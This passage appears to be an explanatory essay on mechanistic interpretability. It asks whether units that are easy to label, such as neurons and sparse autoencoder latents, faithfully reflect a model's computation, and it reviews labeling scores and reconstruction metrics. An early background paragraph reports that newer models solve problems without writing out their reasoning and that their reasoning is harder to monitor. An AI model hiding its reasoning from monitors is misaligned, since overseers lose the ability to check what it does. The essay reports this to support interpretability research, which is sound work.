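# Does making a model's units easy to describe make them less faithful to its computation?

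## Background: why researchers look for units they can describe

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by examining the computation inside it. Researchers in the field now mainly study large language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers the model computes with, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. To understand them, researchers divide the computation into parts and try to describe in a few words what each part does. A "unit" is any such part, whether the model's architecture supplies it or a researcher's tool constructs it.

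*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, in which researchers decompose a network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test those hypotheses. The choice of parts affects the later steps. Researchers tend to prefer parts that are easy to describe, but it is an open question whether parts chosen for that reason match what the model computes.

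The question matters for safety because the other ways of checking a model have gaps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a long-term program of decomposing models into interpretable components, but according to Lindsey it now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6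 to 18 months.

### What is inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between the vectors of different tokens, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself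 and all the layers pass information to each other through it.

An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by this strength. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where n is a neuron's strength and w is its output vector.

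In a toy model, the residual stream has two numbers and the MLP has three neurons. The text so far is "The capital of France is", and the activation at the last token is (2, 1). The first number is the model's score for "Rome" as the next word and the second is its score for "Paris", so "Rome" leads before the MLP acts.

- Neuron A has input weights (1, −1). Its total is 2 − 1 = 1. Its output vector is (0, 3), so it adds (0, 3).
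- Neuron B has input weights (−1, 1). Its total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so it adds nothing.
- Neuron C has input weights (0.5, 1). Its total is 1 + 1 = 2. Its output vector is (0.5, 0), so it adds (1, 0).

The stream becomes (2, 1) + (0, 3) + (1, 0) = (3, 4), and Paris now leads. In real models the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

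Neurons look like natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Nothing comparable singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream, and the weights around it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for places where the architecture makes individual coordinates special.

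### Neurons that resist a label

If a neuron fired only on text about France, an analyst could label it "France". The label would be good to the extent that it predicted when the neuron fired and how it affected the output. Many neurons can't be labeled this way because they fire on unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

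Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define it as a neuron that fires strongly on two distinct concepts and that, when its strength is changed, alters the model's behavior with respect to both.

In the toy model, neuron A's total depends only on the difference between two numbers, so it fires at strength 1 on both (2, 1) and (5, 4), whatever text produced them. This suggests how one neuron can come to respond to unrelated kinds of text. For the neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, the label "Korean text" would miss the citations, the dialogue and the HTTP requests. A label listing all four would be accurate as far as anyone has checked, but it wouldn't help predict a fifth. Nor could an analyst who traced an answer back to this neuron tell from the label which of the four had mattered. Researchers dispute how much of a problem this is in practice. Cammarata,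 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, both challenge the field's reasons for moving away from neurons.

### The superposition hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input or the upcoming output that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. One example might be that the text is in Korean. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between the directions. There would then be too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so single neurons would take part in representing several features.

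As an example, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) represents red, green and blue in two dimensions by pointing them in directions 120 degrees apart. An activation that contains only red is an arrow of length 1 toward red. Projecting the arrow onto a color's direction measures how much of that color is present. The result is 1 for red and −0.5 for each of green and blue. The negative values are interference, and a ReLU removes them. If red and green are both present, the projection onto each is only 0.5. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be with no color. So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

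A space of n dimensions has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

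These networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real models. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it because they can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron. The model must predict the next token from four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each has its own correct token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that fires on two features, even though one neuron with one output direction has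 nothing in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

If features are directions and only a few are present at once, a researcher can try to recover them by searching for a long list of directions that rebuild the model's activations when added together a few at a time. This list is called a dictionary. Each entry is called a latent rather than a feature because a tool learns it, and it may not correspond to a feature of the model.

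The most common tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations collected from a finished model. For each activation, an encoder computes a strength for every latent, much as an MLP computes the strengths of its neurons. A cutoff then sets most of the strengths to zero. In the version that *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses for evaluation, only the k largest survive. A decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each surviving latent's direction by its strength and adding up the results. With the three colors, an ideal encoder would turn the activation (1, 0), pure red, into the strengths 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder would turn these back into (1, 0). The code has three numbers where the activation had two, but only one is active, and an analyst can read it as "red".

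Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents and testing sizes up to 131,072. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and penalizes the SAE for having many latents strongly active at once. It doesn't use the latents' meanings. A person or another language model labels each latent afterwards, based on the inputs on which it is most active. This basic form of training also doesn't account for what the rest of the model does with the activation. Researchers can check that separately by passing the rebuilt activation to the later layers in place of the original and comparing the outputs.

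Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder simple because they were concerned that a stronger algorithm could use the activations to recover features that the model itself cannot access. Finding the best sparse code exactly is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and the model is certainly not solving it. A latent for a feature the model cannot access might have an excellent label and play no part in the computation. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

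### The argument for a trade-off

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if an analyst can interpret its latents' activity and downstream effects, and if the latents together account for a significant share of what the layer does. A dictionary's latents could be easy to interpret but account for little of the layer's computation. The argument that making units easier to describe tends to make them less faithful has four premises.

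1. Short labels require units that are simple and few at a time. A few words can convey one property, and a reader can follow a dozen active units on a token but hardly ten thousand. Sparsity and readability are still different things, though, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the first is a poor stand-in for the second. A method whose units were numerous or internally complex, and whose short labels nonetheless predicted when each unit is active and what it does, would refute this premise.

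2. Forcing a computation into such units leaves something out or distorts it. The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild, the reconstruction error, has no label. Distortion is possible even where the error is small, for instance if a feature occupies a curved surface in the space of activations and the dictionary has only straight directions to cover it with. The superposition hypothesis counts against this premise. If a model's features really are sparse directions, a good dictionary simply lists the model's own parts, and nothing has been forced. What would refute the premise is a sparse dictionary that rebuilt activations almost exactly and whose latents, when researchers intervened on them, behaved like the model's own intermediate causes.

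3. The model uses what is lost. This does not follow from premise 2, since an activation may contain noise, or remnants of earlier steps that no later layer takes up, and a dictionary that dropped those would lose nothing of importance. The premise would be false if researchers could delete everything the units omit and find the model's outputs unchanged, on rare inputs as well as common ones.

4. An audit that reads only the units therefore misses part of the behavior. The "therefore" needs some help. The lost part has to bear on what the auditor wants to know, and the remaining units must not carry the same information in another form. Much also depends on the kind of conclusion. An auditor who finds a latent for deception, and confirms by intervention that it drives deceptive answers, has learned something that a gap elsewhere in the dictionary does not undo. An auditor who finds no such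 latent and concludes that the model does not deceive has made an absence claim, and anything the units omit could overturn it. Evidence against this premise would come from auditors who saw only the units, in models where the units demonstrably omit part of the computation, and who still found every behavior that experimenters had planted there.

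## What it means for a unit to be describable, and how that is scored

A unit's describability on one kind of text is how accurately a reader can predict its behavior from the best short label, without seeing its activity. The reader predicts on which tokens the unit will be active and how strongly, and how the model's output will change if a researcher turns the unit up. Because the definition assumes the best label, a poor score may be due to a badly written label rather than to the unit. The label must be short because a label of any length could list every text on which the unit is active. In practice, scores often ignore length. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, left it out of theirs, although they believe shorter labels are generally more useful.

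### Sparsity, single meanings and plausible labels

Sparsity is a count of how often a unit is active, so computing it takes no label. A unit active on one token in ten thousand is sparse, but it is hard to describe if those tokens have nothing in common. A unit can also be active often and still be easy to describe, such as one active on every token inside quotation marks. Even so, sparser units tend to be easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a language model that keeps only its most active neurons with an ordinary model of the same width. Using only a neuron's label, a judge distinguished text that activates the neuron from text that doesn't with 86.6 percent accuracy for the sparse model and 66.7 percent for the ordinary one, where guessing gives 50. Sparsity is not the only factor, since Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored well above neurons even when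 they counted only the most active neurons on each token.

A describable unit need not have a single meaning either. Paulo and colleagues discuss a latent whose strongest examples concern buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Across its full range of activations, it also responds to "buff" and to "Buffy", the name from the television show. Using a label that listed all three, a judge could distinguish text that activated the latent from text that didn't with 93 percent accuracy. Conversely, a unit might track a single property that no short phrase describes.

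Plausibility is the most misleading of the three, because a reader can judge it without testing anything. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for latents, described one latent in the model Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". That label would probably seem plausible to most readers, but it was wrong about most of the words it covered. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the latent and found that it responded to the ending of "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't".

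### How a language model writes and tests a label

Dictionaries can have millions of latents, too many for people to label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label a smaller model's neurons and then test the labels, and most later pipelines follow the same plan. Paulo and colleagues ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama wrote a short label describing what the snippets had in common. A judge, which can be the same language model, then used the label to predict the latent's activity on other snippets.

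In detection, the judge predicts whether the latent is active on each whole snippet. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active snippets, ten from each tenth of the latent's range of strengths, and 100 silent ones. A common score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on active snippets and its accuracy on silent ones. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

In simulation, the judge predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so if the actual strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, the prediction 0, 0, 3 and 1 gets a perfect score of 1. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection pipeline, points out that simulation can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. If a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a judge that predicts activity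 on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

A third test, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each snippet, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. It is about as cheap as detection. With Llama as the judge, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents at $588 for detection and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

The tests measure slightly different things. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was only 0.44. One label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing because the judge could tell marked web addresses from other marked text. It scored 0.19 on simulation because it did not specify which part of the address would activate the latent. Another label, about linking verbs, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about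 the contexts in which the latent was active.

### A label that fits only the strongest cases

Scores also depend on which snippets the judge sees. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 snippets out of a million. It responds most strongly to snippets about ocean tides, and more weakly to snippets about other things that happen on a schedule, such as ferries, paydays and school terms. The labeling model sees only the strongest cases and writes "ocean tides". With this label, the judge correctly classifies about 99 percent of the inactive snippets. Its results on the active ones, in invented numbers, are as follows.

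| Active snippets | Number | Judged active | Share found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 95 | 95% | 0.970 |
| Middle | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.695 |
| Weakest | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.545 |
| All | 1,000 | 305 | 30.5% | 0.648 |

A researcher who tests the label only on the strongest cases will report 0.97, while one who samples from the whole range will report about 0.65. Neither number measures how well the label would do on ordinary text, where the judge would also call 1 percent of the 999,000 silent snippets active, or 9,990. Of its 10,295 positive answers, 305 would be right, or about 3 percent.

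Real labels show the same pattern. For the "buffer" latent, the label based on the strongest examples scored 0.74 on detection, while the label based on examples from the whole range scored 0.93. Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 latents and found that labels based on top examples were better at ruling out text where the latent is inactive, but worse at recognizing text where it is weakly active. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reports significantly lower simulation scores on random text than on a mixture of random and top-activating text. Its latents still scored higher than the alternatives on both.

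Showing the labeling model examples from the whole activation range does not always help. One latent's strongest examples were about food and leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89 on detection. Given examples from the whole range, Llama missed this pattern and produced a label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

### How far to trust a score

A judge might also get answers right for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia and found that silent snippets had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the silent snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

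The judges apparently did not rely on this cue. When Chen rebuilt the snippets so that counting marks was useless, the score of the one original judge available for retesting hardly changed. In a separate simulation test on text without such cues, a commercial model achieved a correlation of 0.331 using the correct labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. So labels carry information about their latents, but a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret until a researcher has checked how a rule that ignores the label scores on the same snippets.

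Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random sample of snippets, the labeling model and the wording of the label. Together these choices changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. Averages over many latents were fairly steady. On one small model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten highest-scoring latents from one random sample of snippets overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict, for both detection and simulation. An auditor who uses only a handful of latents therefore can't rely on a good average, or on one good score for each latent.

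A low score is also ambiguous, because a better label may exist. Han and colleagues built a system that proposes several labels for a latent, writes text to test each one, and revises them. They also measured whether a label could be used to write new text that activates the latent. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia's labels scored only 0.12 on this measure, though they scored 0.52 at predicting activity on existing text. The revised labels for the same latents reached 0.67 and 0.68. Han and colleagues sampled only ten latents per layer, but the large gain suggests that many of the original failures came from the labels.

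### Labels for triggers and labels for effects

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether a label predicts when a unit is active. They don't test the other half of the definition, which is what the unit does to the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Turning it up makes the model write about war. Either fact alone would mislead an analyst, but together they show that the unit promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

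They used two methods to write output-side labels. The first multiplies the unit's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into next-token scores, and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. The second increases the unit's activation on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then summarizes the list, as it would summarize snippets for an input-side label.

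Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label against both the inputs that activate the unit and the unit's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first set activated the unit more on average. For the output test, they had the model under study write text with the unit turned up, and again with each of two random units turned up. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

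On SAE latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, input-side labels passed the output test 49 percent of the time, against 55 and 57 percent for the two kinds of output-side label. Input-side labels did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they passed it 86 percent of the time, against 71 and 74 percent for the output-side labels. Labels that combined both sources generally did best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy, so small differences on it mean little.

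They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41 percent of cases the labels were similar, and in 13 percent they had no clear relation. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or each described a different aspect of the latent.

For some units, the effect may be much easier to describe than the trigger. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They also found a slight negative correlation between how well labels predicted activity and how well they predicted effects. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a label describes a unit's effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident of GPT-4's neuron labels had little to no causal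 efficacy. Some newer work, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), scores labels on both activity and effects.

### Running a model on its labels

If labels fully captured when latents are active, a language model could use them to predict how strongly each latent activates on a text, and the SAE's encoder would be unnecessary. EleutherAI tried this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE that has about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 are active on a given token. The SAE's decoder turns the predicted strengths into an activation, and the rest of Gemma runs from there. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder this way almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

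EleutherAI then looked for the source of the damage by splitting the task into three.

- **Finding the active latents.** Llama 3.1 8B identified 42 percent of them from labels based on the whole range of activity, and 34 percent from labels based on top examples. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B managed 44 percent. The best result was 58 percent, from the smaller model when it also saw each label's fuzzing score.
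- **Ruling out the inactive latents.** The judge was right about roughly 90 percent of them. With 131,000 latents, that leaves some 13,000 false alarms, compared with 50 latents that are really active. EleutherAI estimates that the judge would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. Counting only answers given with more than 99.9 percent confidence still left about 170 latents, and only 1 percent of the time did these include one that was active.
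- **Estimating strength.** Even for latents known to be active, the correlation between predicted and actual strength was only about 0.2.

To measure the damage in more detail, EleutherAI used an easier test. The judge only had to identify which latents were active, without estimating their strengths, and false alarms did not count. EleutherAI then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. When the judge missed some of the most active latents, the divergence could exceed 10 nats. At 10 nats, the altered model assigns about 22,000 times less probability, on a geometric average, to the tokens the original predicts.

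The results were better when the judge identified the strongest latents. Correctly identifying the most active 20 percent and keeping only those gave a divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. Judges also recognize strongly active latents more often than weak ones. Missing weak activity may therefore matter less than the detection scores suggest, at least on ordinary text.

This is a stricter test than detection. Detection typically gives the judge a sample in which a large share of the snippets are active, so a judge that is right about 90 percent of the silent ones scores well. In the full replacement, silent latents outnumber active ones by more than 2,000 to one, so the same accuracy would produce far more false activations than real ones. Detection also requires only a yes or no for a whole snippet, whereas the decoder requires a strength for every latent on a particular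 token. Finally, errors that detection would score separately add up in a single activation, which the later layers use.

The result depends on the labels and on judges much weaker than today's models, so it does not show that the latents are impossible to describe. A better judge might get more out of the same text. Detection and fuzzing scores were also informative, since labels that scored higher on them did better in EleutherAI's test. But an analyst can learn roughly what a latent is about from a label that is far from good enough to replace the latent.

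### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights to test whether a describable unit is necessarily a piece of what the model has learned. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random networks were Pythia models before any training. They made the others by replacing the weights of trained models with random numbers of similar scale, sometimes including the table that gives each token its starting vector. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored their labels, mainly by fuzzing.

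In many settings the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. This may be because a random network still receives the same starting vector each time a word appears, and its layers can preserve that regularity. An SAE can then find a direction for the word, and a label such as "the word 'papers'" will predict the latent's activity very well. In the largest model before training, for example, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". When Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random vector at every appearance, scores fell to near chance, which fits this explanation.

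The trained networks differed from the random ones in a way that average scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones the latents stayed active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and matched their labels well.

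Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They note that a random network also performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this faithfully. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one main dataset, and they call their measure of spread preliminary. The overlap between trained and random scores was also weaker in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. Chen cites related work in which SAEs with random feature directions scored close to trained SAEs.

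A high score is therefore evidence that a unit follows some pattern in the text that a label can express. The pattern may come from the text itself, with no contribution from training. Researchers can also produce high scores by searching for them. Bau Lab's notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe how Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in a model's activations to raise their simulation scores. At one layer, the adjusted directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The search favored directions whose activity a judge could predict from a label, without testing whether later layers used them.

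## What it means for a unit to be faithful, and how that is measured

A unit with a good label may still be a poor guide to what the model computes. Researchers use the word "faithful" in three senses when they describe units.

Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the activation rebuilt from the units matches the original. Behavioral faithfulness is how little the model's outputs change when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the units and their interactions match the intermediate causes of the model's output.

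One system can reproduce another's outputs and internal states perfectly without computing them the same way. Suppose a calculator adds any two numbers from 0 to 99, column by column, carrying a 1 when the right-hand digits add up to 10 or more. A lookup table with 10,000 rows, one for each pair of numbers, always gives the same answer as the calculator. With extra columns listing what the calculator's memory held at each step, the table would reproduce its internal states as well. But the table only stores the answers and doesn't add. Changing the carry inside the calculator changes its answer, while changing the carry written in a row of the table leaves the answer in that row the same. The table also has no row for 100 + 7.

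An SAE could become a table of this kind. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could give every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it would reveal no structure in the model.

### How closely the rebuilt activation matches

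The usual measure of reconstruction fidelity is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its rebuilt version, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and one that always equals the average scores 0.

Papers do not all use the same formula. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, divides by ‖x‖² without subtracting the average. If an activation is a single number that is 9 half the time and 11 the other half, a reconstruction that is always 10 does not distinguish the two values. It scores 0 on the formula that subtracts the average and about 99 percent on the one that does not.

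Neither formula measures whether a rebuild keeps the parts of an activation that later layers use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, and later layers ignore it. The second is 1 or −1, and the model's answer depends on its sign. The variances are 100 and 1, so a rebuild that keeps only the first number explains 99 percent of the variance but reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Keeping only the second number preserves every answer, even though it explains only 1 percent of the variance.

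### How much the outputs change

Researchers test behavior by comparing the original model with a patched model, which runs on the rebuilt activation from some layer onward. The most common measure is cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

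Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, include a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the original model's loss, H* is the patched model's loss, and H₀ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. The score is 1 if the patched model does as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than the zero-ablated model.

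KL divergence, the measure in EleutherAI's replacement test, ignores which token actually came next. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the patched model gives it q(t), the divergence is:

KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that divergence measures closeness to the original model's predictions, while loss measures closeness to the correct answers. The two measures can give different results. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the patched model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, both models have a loss of 0.69 nats, but the divergence between them is 0.42 nats.

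A patched model can even have a lower loss than the original, as *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports for an SAE that works within the part of the activation most relevant to prediction. Its loss recovered would be above 100 percent, even though the patched model's predictions differ from the original's. KL divergence is therefore a better measure of faithfulness than loss recovered.

### What a high recovery score can hide

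Loss recovered depends heavily on the zero-ablation baseline. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, zero ablation raises it to 12.0, and the patched model's loss is 2.15. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.15) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98.5 percent.

The same SAE looks much worse when its loss is converted into training compute. Suppose that a model trained with a fraction C of the original's compute would have a loss of 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1). At C = 1, this gives the original model's loss of 2.0. It gives the patched model's loss of 2.15 when C^(−0.1) is 1.3, so C is 1.3^(−10), or about 0.073. The patched model therefore predicts text only as well as a model trained with about one-fourteenth of the compute. Other values on the same invented curve are as follows.

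| Patched model's loss | Loss recovered | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 2.6 times less |
| 2.15 | 98.5% | 14 times less |
| 2.50 | 95% | about 1,000 times less |
| 3.00 | 90% | about 59,000 times less |

The scores are high because zeroing the residual stream partway through a model ruins its output almost completely, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) follows SAEBench in dividing KL divergence by its zero-ablation value, which has the same problem.

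OpenAI published both kinds of figure for GPT-4 in 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced those activations, the loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

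Few later papers report a compute figure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and call the measure pretraining compute recovered. To calculate it, they find the point on the model's own training curve where its loss equalled that of its decomposed version. Their method divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. They applied it to almost all the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter on each token. For each token, this network selected an average of 205 of the about 10,000 pieces in use.

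With all the pieces switched on, the decomposition had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model, and recovered 82 percent of the compute. With only the selected pieces on, the loss was 2.94 and the decomposition recovered 12 percent. When Bushnaq and colleagues turned the unselected pieces down by random amounts instead of switching them off, it recovered 27 percent. The version sparse enough for a person to study therefore did about as well on this measure as the GPT-4 SAE. The two results are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of a very large model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly all of a tiny one. They also warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

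### Whether compute is the right yardstick

The argument for converting loss into compute is that equal increases in loss do not mean equal damage. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A capable model can also lose much of its internal structure and still predict most common tokens well. A dictionary might therefore miss a large share of a model's features while raising its average loss by only a small fraction of a nat.

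Raw loss increases are hard to interpret for this reason. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports them for nine models. The increase was about 0.08 nats for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B, although GPT-2 started from a loss of 3.96 and Gemma from 2.88. By the compute argument, Gemma probably lost more, but nobody can say how much more without a training curve for each model. The two models also split text into tokens differently, which makes the comparison harder still.

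The main reply is that an SAE may still work well for the particular jobs researchers want it to do, even if it removes most of a model's effective compute. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on measures such as loss recovered did not reliably come with better performance on practical tasks. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, scored slightly worse than other designs on these measures but much better on tests of whether it separated different concepts. The researchers regard a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

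Usefulness is hard to measure. Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two check whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. At one common setting, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. None of the six tests distinguished between SAEs as clearly and consistently as reconstruction error did.

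The two sides are partly answering different questions. Usefulness on a task matters more to an analyst who needs one latent for a known property. For claims that something is absent, equivalent training compute gives a better sense than loss recovered of how much the dictionary leaves out, but it doesn't show what is missing. A patched GPT-4 with the same loss as a weaker model may not have the same abilities as that model, because the damage could be spread across many skills or concentrated in a few.

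### A guarantee about behavior

All of these scores are averages over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a statistical guarantee, which they call a certificate, about all text from the same source. They first run calibration text through an SAE and list every latent that is ever among the 64 strongest. This list is the pool. On separate text, cut into sequences of 32 tokens, they then measure three quantities:

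- the proxy risk, which is the patched model's average loss when the SAE may use only latents in the pool
- the reconstruction loss gap, which is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and that of the patched model with all latents allowed
- the support mismatch, which is how often the SAE needs a latent from outside the pool.

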